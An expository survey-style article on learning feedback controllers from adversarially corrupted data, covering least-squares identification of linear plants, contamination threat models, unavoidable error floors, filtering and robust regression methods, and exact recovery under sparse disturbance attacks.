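# Learning-based control from adversarially corrupted data: known guarantees and their limits

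## Learning a controller from data, and where the data can be altered

Learning-based control is the design of feedback controllers from measurements of a physical system, which control engineers call the plant. Classical design starts instead from equations that an engineer has derived. In learning-based control, a computer logs how the plant responds to various inputs, fits a model to the log (some methods skip the model) and turns the result into a rule that maps each new measurement to an input. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the underlying mathematics, lists self-driving cars and critical infrastructure among the applications.

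An adversary who can alter part of the log, through a sensor, a network link or the stored file, can therefore alter the controller without touching the plant. The guarantees against this all bound the model's error or the controller's extra control cost, provided that the adversary stays within a stated limit and the plant meets stated conditions. They usually allow a small probability that the bound fails. Papers define the limit on the adversary in ways that cannot be converted into one another, and a bound that holds against one kind of tampering may be worthless against another.

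### The plant, the record and least squares

Most of the theory concerns a linear plant that moves in discrete steps:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state, a list of n numbers that describe the plant's condition at time t (positions, speeds, temperatures). The controller applies the input u(t), and w(t) is random noise. The matrices A and B are fixed but unknown to the learner. A trajectory is an uninterrupted sequence of recorded states and inputs, of length T. An experimenter who can reset the plant collects N trajectories. On many plants the sensors measure only a noisy combination of the state variables, called the output, which makes learning a controller harder.

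Two successive states, with the input applied between them, form a transition, and each transition is one noisy equation about A and B. Least squares picks the two matrices that minimise the sum of squared one-step prediction errors, Σ ‖x(t+1) − A x(t) − B u(t)‖². If z(t) stands for the state and input stacked into one vector, a little algebra gives the error exactly:

estimate − truth = (Σ w(t) z(t)ᵀ) (Σ z(t) z(t)ᵀ)⁻¹

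The noise at time t is independent of the state and input at time t, so the products in the first sum largely cancel, and that sum grows only like √T. The second sum adds up squares and grows like T. Their ratio shrinks like 1/√T, so four times as much data halves the error. For a stable plant of dimension n without inputs, *Joint learning of a network of linear dynamical systems* (2025) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most of order √((n + log(1/δ))/T) in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector.

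*Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania et al., 2018) proved that least squares is nearly optimal on clean data from a single trajectory. It also found that more unstable plants are easier to identify, because their larger states make the same noise relatively smaller. The analysis is simpler with N independent trajectories. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania et al., 2017) kept only the last transition of each trajectory, so that no two data points shared any noise, and obtained an error of order 1/√N.

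All of this requires the matrix Σ z(t) z(t)ᵀ to have an inverse, and its smallest eigenvalue to grow as data accumulate. Engineers call this condition persistent excitation. It means that the recorded inputs vary enough for the data to determine the system. A log in which the input was always zero contains no information about B. A log in which the controller always applied u(t) = K x(t) cannot determine A and B, because for any matrix Δ, the plant with matrices A − ΔK and B + Δ produces the same trajectories under that controller. Operators therefore add small random signals to the input while they collect data. Willems' lemma, which lets a designer work from stored trajectories without fitting a model, relies on the same condition.

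### From the model to the controller

The standard design target is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The designer picks weighting matrices Q for the state and R for the input, then looks for the controller that minimises the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The best controller is linear feedback, u(t) = K x(t), and the Riccati equation gives K from A and B.

The learner has only estimates of A and B. Certainty equivalence means computing K as if these estimates were exact. This works well on clean data. Tsiamis and colleagues report that the extra cost grows with the square of the model error, so it falls roughly like 1/T. This result requires estimates that are already good enough for the computed controller to stabilise the true plant, that is, to keep its state from growing without bound. Corrupted data can make the estimates too inaccurate to meet this condition.

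A controller may also learn while it runs. Its regret is the cost it accumulates beyond that of the best controller for the true system. For a plant with n states and m inputs, the best achievable regret over T steps on clean data is of order √(n m² T), so the average regret per step goes to zero as T grows. Part of the regret comes from the random signals that keep the data informative.

### One false transition

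Take a plant with a single state,

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where the noise has variance 1 and the designer already knows that the input enters with coefficient 1. Someone logs 100 transitions with the input switched off. Left alone, the state settles to a variance of 1/(1 − 0.64), about 2.78, so the squared states in the log sum to about 278. Least squares reduces here to a ratio, Σ x(t) x(t+1) divided by Σ x(t)², which comes to about 222/278, or 0.8. A real log would scatter around that value. A classical result of Mann and Wald, which Tsiamis and colleagues recount, puts the standard deviation of the estimate at √((1 − 0.8²)/100), or 0.06.

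Suppose the log is a table with one transition per row, and an adversary adds a row recording a transition from 10 to −30. The numerator falls by 300 and the denominator rises by 100. The new estimate is (222 − 300)/(278 + 100), or about −0.2, so one row in 101 has moved the estimate by roughly seventeen standard deviations and changed its sign.

If the designer puts no price on the input, the LQR solution is simply to cancel the dynamics, so the controller applies minus the estimated coefficient times the state. With the correct estimate the loop becomes x(t+1) = w(t), which has variance 1. With the poisoned estimate the controller applies +0.2 x(t) where it should apply −0.8 x(t), and the true loop becomes

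x(t+1) = (0.8 + 0.2) x(t) + w(t) = x(t) + w(t)

This is a random walk. Its variance grows by one per step and reaches 100 after a hundred steps, whereas without a controller the plant's variance would have stayed at 2.78. Before rounding, the loop coefficient is 1.006, slightly above the stability limit of 1.

In general, a false row from y to z shifts the estimate by y(z − ây)/(S + y²), where â is the clean estimate and S is the sum of squared states. For any fixed nonzero y, the shift grows without limit as z does. More clean data raises S, so the adversary needs a more extreme z to do the same harm, but the attack is still possible. With 10,000 clean transitions, the adversary needs a row from 10 to about −2,800. Least squares therefore has a breakdown point of zero, where the breakdown point is the corrupted share of the data beyond which an estimator's error can grow arbitrarily large.

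A simple plausibility check would catch a reading of −30 on a plant whose state rarely leaves the range from −5 to 5. The adversary can instead use rows in which both values look ordinary. Ten rows that each record a jump from 3.3 to −3.3, with each value about two standard deviations from zero, bring the estimate down to about 0.29. It takes about 32 such rows to reach −0.2. Each jump is about six noise standard deviations away from what the true model predicts, so a learner that had the true model could detect these rows at once. But the learner does not have it and is using the data to estimate it.

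### False readings and pushes on the plant

That example let the adversary forge a transition by itself. In a stored trajectory this is impossible, because each reading ends one transition and begins the next. Write x̃(t) for the recorded state and θ(t) for the difference between the recorded and the true one. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, show what a learner then sees on a plant without inputs:

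x̃(t+1) = A x̃(t) + w(t) + [θ(t+1) − A θ(t)]

The bracket is nonzero only where at least one of the two readings is false. Each reading belongs to at most two transitions, so s false readings spoil at most 2s transitions. The exact number depends on where the false readings fall. *Bounded Influence Propagation τ-Estimation* (2016) distinguishes isolated outliers from patchy ones, which occur consecutively. In the middle of a trajectory, ten isolated false readings spoil twenty transitions, while ten consecutive ones spoil eleven. An adversary who falsifies every second reading spoils every transition, even though half the readings are true.

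This is record corruption: the data change while the plant behaves normally. A disturbance attack is the opposite case. The adversary pushes the plant itself, say by tampering with an actuator, and the sensors record the resulting states truthfully:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) + v(t)

The push v(t) affects all later states through A, but it appears in only one equation. Each later transition starts from the plant's actual state and follows the true dynamics.

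Time-series statisticians call these two kinds of corruption additive and innovation outliers. An additive outlier contaminates only the observation at its own time, while the effect of an innovation outlier spreads to later observations, as *Robust tests for parameter change in conditionally heteroscedastic time series models* (2025) explains. The pattern reverses in the prediction errors of autoregressive models, which predict each value from earlier ones. There, an innovation outlier disturbs one error term and an additive outlier disturbs several, as *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* (2026) points out. Since least squares works on prediction errors, an attack that alters a single observation can harm the learner more than one whose effect spreads through the states.

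In the scalar plant, altering one reading in the data can change the estimate much more than disturbing the plant itself. If a reading near zero, with neighbours near zero, appears in the trajectory as 30, the denominator gains 900, the numerator hardly changes, and the estimate drops from 0.8 to about 0.19. If instead a push of 30 hits the plant at the same moment, the state runs through roughly 30, 24, 19.2 and so on back to its normal range. These large states add about 2,500 to the denominator and 2,000 to the numerator, so the estimate stays at 0.8. Its standard deviation falls from 0.06 to about 0.02 because the push has excited the plant.

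Pushes can still ruin an estimate if they come often enough. An adversary who applies v(t) = −x(t) at every step makes the plant behave as if its coefficient were −0.2, so even an accurate log yields the same wrong model as the forged row did. The theorems on disturbance attacks therefore bound how often attacks can happen but not how large they can be. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (Kim and Lavaei, 2025) assumes a small probability of attack at each time step and allows arbitrary attack values. *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (2024) allows any attack probability p below one half. Both papers replace least squares with another estimator.

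According to *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), well-designed detectors catch most attacks, and controllers then correct for them. The paper focuses on the rarer stealthy attack, in which an adversary with complete knowledge of the plant shapes the disturbance to avoid detection.

When the sensors give only outputs, the learner must predict each output from the last k outputs and inputs, so one false output can spoil up to k + 1 rows of the regression. In the analysis that Tsiamis and colleagues describe, k has to grow with log T, so the number of rows that one false reading can spoil grows too. According to *Robust estimation for ARMA models* (2009), a single outlier can affect every later prediction error in models whose noise has memory. If the controller runs on the false readings, applying u(t) = K x̃(t), a false reading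 θ(t) also disturbs the plant by BKθ(t). Later transitions remain valid as long as the log contains the input that the controller actually applied.

### What the adversary may do

A threat model specifies what the adversary can change, what it knows when choosing the changes, and how much change the theorem allows. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, classify adversaries by whether they see the clean data first and whether they can add false records, remove true ones, or both.

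Strong contamination is the most demanding of the standard models. As *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines it, the adversary sees all the clean samples before choosing which fraction ε to replace and what values to substitute, with no restriction on either. Replacing samples also deletes the originals. This matters in control because the adversary can erase the data from the few moments when the plant moved enough to be informative.

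In Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each sample comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution of the adversary's choosing with probability ε. The adversary fixes that distribution in advance and cannot target particular records. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the number of false samples is fixed only on average and has no cap. With 100 samples and ε = 0.05, the average is five, but about 3% of data sets contain ten or more. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a somewhat stronger variant, in which the adversary may shift the whole sampling distribution by a total-variation distance of ε, and so can thin out true samples as well as add false ones.

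An oblivious adversary must choose which records to alter without looking at the data, but definitions differ on how it may choose the false values. Canonne and colleagues require it to fix them in advance too. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi require only that the times of attack be independent of the trajectory, and allow arbitrary false values, even ones that depend on the unaltered readings. This second adversary is stronger, and a theorem for the first does not cover it.

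Keeping the training data secret would be a partial defence if an oblivious adversary, who cannot see the data, were weaker than one who can, a possibility that Canonne and colleagues raise. They report that the two adversaries appear to have equal power when the task is to estimate a mean, a covariance or a linear regression from independent samples, since the learner needs about as much data against either. They did find a difference in testing whether a high-dimensional mean is zero. When the dimension is very large, a tester facing an oblivious adversary needs only a fraction ε of the samples that it needs against one who sees the data, up to logarithmic factors. However, their tester is too slow to run at scale, and they give evidence that the advantage disappears for fast algorithms. Identifying a plant is an estimation problem, so secrecy looks like a weak defence for it, but these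 results are for independent samples, and samples along a trajectory are dependent.

Some limits apply to the size of the changes. A cumulative corruption budget C requires the total Σ ‖x̃(t) − x(t)‖ to stay below C, however the adversary spreads the changes over time. In the scalar example, replacing a row near zero with the false row from 10 to −30 adds about 32 to this total, and replacing it with the row from 10 to −2,800 adds about 2,800. A budget of 40 allows the first change but not the second, whereas a limit of one altered row allows both. Some guarantees for least squares can therefore be proved under a budget but not under a limit on the number of altered rows.

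Whether an adversary alters whole trajectories or single readings matters as much as how much data it alters. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (Kanakeri and Mitra, 2025) allows the adversary to rewrite whole trajectories, up to a share ε of the N collected. With 50 trajectories of 100 readings each and ε = 0.02, one trajectory may be entirely false. An adversary who may instead alter 1% of single readings can change 50 of them. That could be one in every trajectory, which would leave no clean trajectories for a method that needs most of them to be clean.

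A similar mismatch arises with sensors. An adversary who controls one of ten sensors can falsify one entry in every recorded state, which corrupts 100% of the records but only a tenth of the numbers. Models of sensor tampering limit how many sensors are tampered with and allow those sensors' readings to be arbitrary at all times. They require enough redundancy that the untampered sensors alone determine the state. In shared learning, where many operators pool logs or model updates from similar plants, corruption is counted by participant. A dishonest participant resembles a corrupted trajectory, but participants usually take part in many rounds and can adapt each message to what the others have learned so far.

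| Threat model | What the adversary alters | Who chooses, and when | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contamination | Any records, with any replacement | The adversary, after seeing all clean data | Share ε of the records |
| Huber contamination | Records that chance picks out | Chance picks the records; the adversary fixes the distribution of false values in advance | Probability ε per record; no cap on the count |
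| Oblivious adversary | Records at preselected times | The adversary, who picks the times without seeing the data; rules for the values vary | Share ε or number s of records |
| Cumulative budget | Any records | The adversary, often step by step | Total size C of all changes |
| Whole trajectories | Every reading in the chosen trajectories | The adversary, after seeing all clean data | Share ε of the N trajectories |
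| Sensor channels | All readings from certain sensors | The adversary, who picks the sensors once and the values freely | Number of sensors |
| Participants in shared learning | Everything that certain participants send | The adversary, who picks the participants once and the messages round by round | Share ε of the participants |
| Disturbance attack | The motion of the plant; the record stays truthful | Usually chance picks the times and the adversary the size | Probability p of an attack at each step |

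Many of the algorithms also take the limit as an input. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi assume that the learner knows s. Canonne and colleagues assume that it knows ε, but argue that nothing is lost because the learner can compute and use the largest ε it can tolerate with its number of samples. An operator who has found one forged row in a log still cannot tell from the theorem whether there are others, and has to get the limit from outside the data.

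## The error that remains however much data is collected

Suppose the operator does know the limit, for instance that at most 5% of the records are false. Whatever the algorithm, the error then stops shrinking at some positive value, called the error floor, instead of approaching zero as it does on clean data. This floor is easiest to derive when the records are independent, the case that robust statistics has studied most thoroughly.

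Experiments that last a single step produce independent records. For example, an engineer might test a plant with one state and the input switched off by resetting the state to x = 1 before each trial, running the plant for one step, and recording the new state. The result is a + w, where a is the unknown coefficient and w is Gaussian noise with variance 1. Estimating a therefore means estimating the mean of a Gaussian from N independent draws. On clean data, the average of the draws has a standard error of 1/√N.

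### Why the false records must be a minority

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.8 and the adversary controls half of the records. The adversary simulates a plant with coefficient −0.2 and fills its half of the log with the results. If the real plant instead had coefficient −0.2 and the adversary simulated 0.8, the log would look the same, so an algorithm can only guess which half came from the real plant. More trials do not help, because the adversary still controls half of the records. The adversary could also simulate any other coefficient, such as 500, so the error has no upper bound.

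If the learner already knows something about the plant, such as that it is stable, the adversary can imitate a different stable plant. Some guarantees hold even when more than half of the data is attacked, but only against adversaries who cannot imitate a second plant this freely.

### Two plants that produce the same data

An adversary with fewer than half of the records can still imitate a second plant, provided that it is close enough to the real one. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probability densities of a trial's result under two candidate coefficients. Under Huber contamination, the adversary succeeds if it can find densities q₁ and q₂ for its false results such that

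(1 − ε) p₁ + ε q₁ = (1 − ε) p₂ + ε q₂

It can do this by filling gaps. If p₁ is the truth, it puts false results where p₂ is higher than p₁, and if p₂ is the truth it does the reverse. Both sides then equal (1 − ε) times the larger of the two densities at each point. The area to fill is (1 − ε) times the total variation distance between p₁ and p₂, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. The adversary has an area of ε available, so the trick works whenever

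total variation distance ≤ ε/(1 − ε)

*A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) states that the resulting error in any statistical model is at least of the order of the largest gap between two parameters that satisfy this inequality. At ε = 1/2 the right-hand side reaches 1. Since no total variation distance exceeds 1, every pair of plants then satisfies the inequality, and the honest-majority requirement follows as a special case.

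For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means Δ apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With ε = 0.05, this distance can be as large as 0.0526, which gives Δ ≈ 0.132. Plants with coefficients 0.8 and 0.932 can thus generate logs with the same distribution. No estimate can be closer than 0.066 to both coefficients, so for at least one of the two plants, an algorithm errs by 0.066 or more with probability at least one half, however many trials are run. On clean data, the standard error would fall to 0.066 after about 230 trials.

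The false results in this attack look ordinary. When the coefficient is 0.8, they all lie above the midpoint of 0.866, by about 1.25 noise standard deviations on average, and only one in twenty is more than 2.5 standard deviations above it. With enough data, the learner could notice that the log does not quite follow a bell curve and conclude that someone has tampered with it, but it still could not tell in which direction.

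The median of the results attains this floor. Under Huber contamination, an adversary shifts the median most by putting all the false results on one side. The median m then satisfies 0.95 Φ(m) = 0.5, which again gives m = 0.066.

Chen and colleagues also show how to attain the right order of error in models that have no obvious median. To compare two candidate plants, they take the set of results that are more likely under the first plant than the second, and compute the share of records that fall in it. The candidate whose predicted share is closer to the observed share wins. For 0.8 against 0.932, the set is everything below 0.866. The predicted shares are 52.6% and 47.4%, and the observed share in the contaminated log is exactly 50%, so the two candidates tie. A single false record, however extreme, changes the share by at most 1/N. The procedure compares every pair of candidates in a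 fine grid and keeps the one that loses least often. It does not require ε, which, as Chen and colleagues note, cannot be estimated from the data when the false records are unrestricted. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of unknown coefficients, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

Strong contamination raises the error floor because the adversary can delete low results as well as insert high ones. For large N, the half-gap Δ/2 satisfies Φ(Δ/2) = 1/2 + ε, so it is 0.126 at ε = 0.05, nearly double the earlier value. The median also attains this floor.

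### How the floor depends on the noise

A Gaussian shifted by a small Δ is at a total variation distance of about 0.4Δ from the original. The error floor for Gaussian noise under Huber contamination is therefore about 1.25ε when the corrupted share ε is small, so halving ε halves the floor. This proportionality depends on the thin tails of Gaussian noise. Uncorrupted results almost never land far from the mean, so a learner can discount distant ones.

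If the learner knows only that the noise has mean zero and variance at most 1, results far from the rest may be genuine. Suppose that 90% of the recorded results equal some value c, 5% equal c + 4.48 and 5% equal c − 4.48. If the lower group is forged and the upper group is real noise, the coefficient is c + 0.236. If the upper group is forged instead, the coefficient is c − 0.236. The honest noise has variance 1 in both cases. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart, so its error is at least 0.236 in one of them. For a forged fraction ε, this construction gives an error of at least √(ε/(1 − 2ε)), which behaves like √ε when ε is small.

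| Corrupted share ε | Gaussian noise, Huber contamination | Gaussian noise, strong contamination | Variance at most 1, Huber contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.101 |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.126 | 0.236 |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.253 | 0.354 |
| 0.20 | 0.319 | 0.524 | 0.577 |
| 0.40 | 0.967 | 1.282 | 1.414 |

The table gives the error, in noise standard deviations, that no algorithm can avoid in these one-step trials. The assumption about the noise matters most when corruption is rare. Without the Gaussian assumption, the unavoidable error is eight times as large at ε = 0.01, but only about 1.5 times as large at ε = 0.40. The errors in all three columns go to infinity as ε approaches one half.

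Assumptions of intermediate strength give floors between these extremes. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the best possible error is of order ε^(1 − 1/k) when the variance is known and the k-th central moment is bounded, so a bounded fourth moment gives ε^(3/4). If the noise is known only to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the order is ε√log(1/ε). Some assumption is necessary because, without a cap on the variance, the two outlying groups in the example could sit at any distance from c, and the floor would be infinite.

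### Many state variables

If the plant has n states and every trial starts from the first unit vector, (1, 0, ..., 0), each trial gives the first column of A plus noise, so the learner has to estimate a mean with n coordinates. Starting from the other unit vectors gives the other columns.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately keeps every coordinate of the estimate within about 0.066 of the truth at ε = 0.05. But the same false records can shift all the coordinates at once. If each false record is too large in every coordinate, the n errors combine to a Euclidean length of about 0.066√n, which is 0.66 for n = 100.

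A different estimator can avoid that √n. In *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) compare the coordinate-wise median with Tukey's median, a point that is central in every direction, not just along the axes. They prove that Tukey's median has a squared error of order max(n/N, ε²), which no estimator can improve on by more than a constant factor. The coordinate-wise median has a squared error of order n · max(1/N, ε²). Tukey's median can therefore tolerate about √(nN) false records before it loses accuracy, compared with about √N for the coordinate-wise median. However, Tukey's median has a lower breakdown point. Chen and colleagues can extend their guarantee only to corrupted shares below one third, so the honest majority that every estimator needs is not enough for this one.

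Tukey's median also takes too long to compute when n is large. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) set out to find estimators that are both provably robust and fast enough to use.

### Filtering along directions of abnormal variance

Discarding outliers and averaging what remains may not remove the error in high dimension, because the damaging records may not look like outliers. In n = 100 dimensions with unit noise in each coordinate, an honest record lies about √100 = 10 from the mean, since each coordinate contributes about 1 to the squared distance. A false record shifted from the mean by 1 in every coordinate also lies at distance 10. If 5% of the records are shifted this way, with a little scatter so that they are not identical, they move the average by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

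The false records stand out when all the records are projected onto the diagonal direction, in which every coordinate counts equally. The honest records fall mostly between −3 and 3, while the false ones cluster near 10, raising the variance along this direction to about 5.7 when it should be 1. Any attack that shifts the average in some direction also raises the variance there. To move the average by δ, a share ε of false records must lie δ/ε out along that direction on average, which adds at least δ²/ε to the variance. This test misses false records that point in random directions, but they largely cancel in the average and do little harm.

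The filtering algorithm uses this trace. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* presents the following version for honest data with unit variance in every direction.

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the records still in the set.
2. Find the direction in which their variance is largest. This is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If that variance exceeds 1 by no more than a threshold, which for Gaussian noise is of order ε log(1/ε), output the average and stop.
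4. Otherwise give each record a score equal to its squared distance from the average along that direction. Keep the scores of the top share ε and set all the others to zero.
5. Delete each record with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.

Each pass deletes at least the record with the highest score, so the procedure must end. It also deletes some honest records. The proof shows that, as long as the variance is abnormal, the false records hold at least half of the total score, so on average a pass removes at least as many false records as honest ones. With probability at least 2/3, the algorithm never discards more than a fraction 6ε of the honest records. At ε = 0.05 this is 30%, so the constants in the proof are loose, but *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* reports that a few passes are usually enough on real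 data sets. In the diagonal attack with N = 40,000, the 2,000 false records have the top 5% of scores, and the first pass removes most of them.

A careful adversary can stay below the threshold by placing its records about √log(1/ε) from the honest average along one direction. This raises the variance by only about ε log(1/ε) but shifts the average by ε√log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, the shift is 0.087 at ε = 0.05, compared with 0.05 without the logarithm. The error no longer grows with the dimension n, but the number of records needed grows in proportion to n/ε². The learner must also know the variance of the honest data. If it has only an upper bound on that variance, a filter of this kind has an error of order √ε, which is the lowest possible in that case.

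*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that removes the logarithm under Huber contamination. The algorithm examines many directions together, since an uncorrupted record seldom deviates far in all of them at once, and it runs in time almost proportional to the size of the data. Under strong contamination, there is evidence that no fast algorithm can remove the logarithm, although a slow one can. The loss is modest, because √log(1/ε) is about 1.7 at ε = 0.05 and 2.1 at ε = 0.01.

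### Regression with varying starting states

If each trial starts from a random x(0) and the log contains both x(0) and x(1), estimating a row of A is a linear regression. The adversary can then forge x(0) as well as x(1).

The two-plant argument still applies. For a one-state system with ε = 0.05, drawing the starting values from a standard normal distribution raises the error floor from 0.066 to 0.083, because many trials start near zero and carry little information about a. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the floor is ten times higher, at 0.83. Weak excitation only slows learning on clean data, but when some of the data are false it also raises the error that more data cannot remove.

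Accuracy is usually measured by the prediction error, which is how far the fitted row misses, on average, when it predicts from a fresh starting state. For Gaussian data with n states and noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible prediction error is of order σ(√(n/N) + ε). Chen and colleagues attained it under Huber contamination, with starting states that vary about equally in all directions, but their tournament is too slow to run at scale. Diakonikolas and colleagues attained it in almost linear time for starting states with unit variance in every direction, by turning the regression into mean estimation. They select records by the value of the outcome, which makes the mean starting state of the selected records proportional to the unknown row.

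A control engineer rarely knows the covariance of the states, because it depends on the matrix A that the experiment is meant to estimate. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) nearly reaches the optimal error without knowing the covariance, but the number of records it needs grows with n². It reports that concurrent methods with weaker assumptions on the data have errors that mostly scale with √ε. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on n to roughly linear, but its error grows with the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the starting states across directions.

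| Method | Contamination | What it assumes about the starting states | Records needed, up to logarithms | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Huber | Gaussian, unit variance in every direction | n/ε² | σε |
| *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* | Strong | Gaussian, covariance unknown | n²/ε² | σε log(1/ε) |
| Adil and colleagues | Strong | Gaussian, covariance unknown, εκ below a constant | n/ε⁴ | σ√(εκ) |

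Taken at face value, n/ε⁴ is smaller than n²/ε² only when n exceeds 1/ε², or 400 states at ε = 0.05. The condition on εκ also matters for real plants. If one state has coefficient 0.99, another has coefficient 0, and both receive unit noise, their steady-state variances are about 50 and 1. κ is then about 50, and the guarantee of Adil and colleagues holds only when the corrupted share of the data is at most on the order of 2%.

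### From independent trials to a trajectory

The two-plant argument applies unchanged to longer experiments if the engineer collects N separate trajectories and the adversary rewrites whole trajectories, because each trajectory then counts as a single record. For hundred-step trajectories from the plant with coefficient 0.8, where the standard error is 0.06, the floor at ε = 0.05 is about 0.066 standard errors, or 0.004.

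Filtering is harder to justify when the adversary alters single readings within one trajectory. Its proof requires that deleting any share ε of the honest records barely changes their mean or variance in any direction. Large independent samples have this property with high probability, but successive states of a plant depend on one another. In a plant with coefficient 0.99, the effect of a disturbance lasts about a hundred steps, so a log of 10,000 steps contains only about a hundred separate excursions. An adversary who controls 5% of the readings can erase several of the largest. But *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) obtains a guarantee for estimating a mean from dependent data under Huber contamination. The bound depends on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting point no longer affects the process, and the algorithm takes this number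 and ε as inputs.

The other obstacle is that every reading belongs to two transitions. In ordinary regression, a trimming method decides separately whether to keep each row. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi show that on a trajectory a row remains only if the method keeps both of its readings, so the keep-or-drop variables are multiplied in pairs, which makes the optimisation harder. The adversary is also constrained, because each false reading has to fit two transitions, whereas in the two-plant argument it could draw every false record freely. The figures of 0.066 and 0.126 are therefore not the floors for learning from a single trajectory.

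## Identifying a system that is attacked at scattered moments

Under a disturbance attack, the recorded states still follow the plant's own equation between pushes. If the plant has no other noise, they follow it exactly:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + v(t), where v(t) = 0 except at the moments of attack

The learner can recover A exactly after a finite time, even without knowing when the attacks happened. Exact recovery is impossible under ordinary Gaussian noise, where the error shrinks no faster than 1/√T. For an adversary that rewrites trajectories instead, Kanakeri and Mitra prove an error bound with a term of order √ε that remains however many trajectories the learner collects.

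### Adding up residuals without squaring them

The residual of a transition is its one-step prediction error under a candidate matrix Â, x(t+1) − Â x(t). The ℓ2-norm estimator minimises the sum of the residuals' lengths, Σ ‖x(t+1) − Â x(t)‖₂, whereas least squares minimises the sum of their squared lengths. The ℓ1-norm estimator minimises the sum of the absolute values of the residuals' entries, Σ ‖x(t+1) − Â x(t)‖₁. Both the ℓ2-norm and ℓ1-norm problems are convex, and standard software can solve them.

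For a plant with one state, the two estimators coincide. Suppose the coefficient is 0.8 and the plant is at rest until a push moves it to 10. It decays to 8 and then 6.4, a second push throws it to −10, and it decays again to −8 and −6.4. The transition from 0 to 10 says nothing about the coefficient, because its starting state is zero. For a candidate coefficient a, the other five transitions contribute

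10|0.8 − a| + 8|0.8 − a| + |−10 − 6.4a| + 10|0.8 − a| + 8|0.8 − a| = 36|0.8 − a| + |10 + 6.4a|

Lowering a from 0.8 by a small amount d reduces the error on the attacked transition by 6.4d but adds 36d to the total error on the four clean ones. Raising a increases both, so the minimum is at exactly 0.8, whereas least squares gives 0.54. With one state, the estimator is a weighted median of the ratios x(t+1)/x(t), with weights |x(t)|, and the ratio 0.8 has 36 of the total weight of 42.4.

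The same reasoning works for matrices. Let Δ be the difference between a candidate and the true A.

1. At the true matrix, each clean transition has a residual of zero. At the candidate, its residual has length ‖Δx(t)‖.
2. An attacked transition has a residual of length ‖v(t)‖ at the true matrix and ‖v(t) − Δx(t)‖ at the candidate. By the triangle inequality, the candidate can save at most ‖Δx(t)‖ here.
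3. The true matrix therefore has a smaller sum than every other candidate if, for every nonzero Δ,

Σ over clean times ‖Δx(t)‖ > Σ over attacked times ‖Δx(t)‖

This is the null space condition, which Feng, Yalcin and Lavaei took from the theory of sparse recovery. With one state, it requires the clean transitions to account for more than half of the total weight Σ |x(t)|. Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Exact Recovery for System Identification With More Corrupt Data Than Clean Data* (2024) that checking the condition with many states is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

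This argument fails if the residuals are squared. A clean transition then adds only ‖Δx(t)‖² to the candidate's sum, which for small Δ is much less than the reduction of about 2 v(t)·Δx(t) on an attacked transition. Some small change to the true matrix almost always lowers the sum, so least squares does not recover that matrix. Persistent noise is also a problem, because it turns the exact zeros in step 1 into small nonzero residuals. *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) handles noise and attacks together by filtering the data with a threshold.

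### When attacks cancel one another

The null space condition is stricter than necessary because it allows for the possibility that every attack pulls the estimate the same way. For a small Δ, the length of an attacked residual falls by about (v(t)/‖v(t)‖₂)·Δx(t), which may be positive or negative. Since the problem is convex, it is enough to compare the true matrix with its near neighbours. The true matrix is the only minimiser of the ℓ2-norm sum if, for every nonzero Δ,

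Σ over clean times ‖Δx(t)‖₂ > Σ over attacked times (v(t)/‖v(t)‖₂)·Δx(t)

Yalcin and colleagues work with an equivalent form of the non-strict version, which says when the true matrix is a minimiser. For each clean transition, one must be able to choose a vector γ(t) of length at most 1 such that

Σ over clean times γ(t) x(t)ᵀ = Σ over attacked times (v(t)/‖v(t)‖₂) x(t)ᵀ

Each clean transition can thus offset a pull of limited strength in any direction. Because the condition divides v(t) by its length, a push of 1,000 pulls no harder than a push of 1 in the same direction from the same state.

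Suppose a system has one state, and attacks with a total weight of 60 pull the estimate up while attacks with a total weight of 50 pull it down. The clean transitions have a total weight of 20. The attacks' net pull is 10, which is less than the clean weight, so the estimate is exact even though only about 15% of the total weight is clean.

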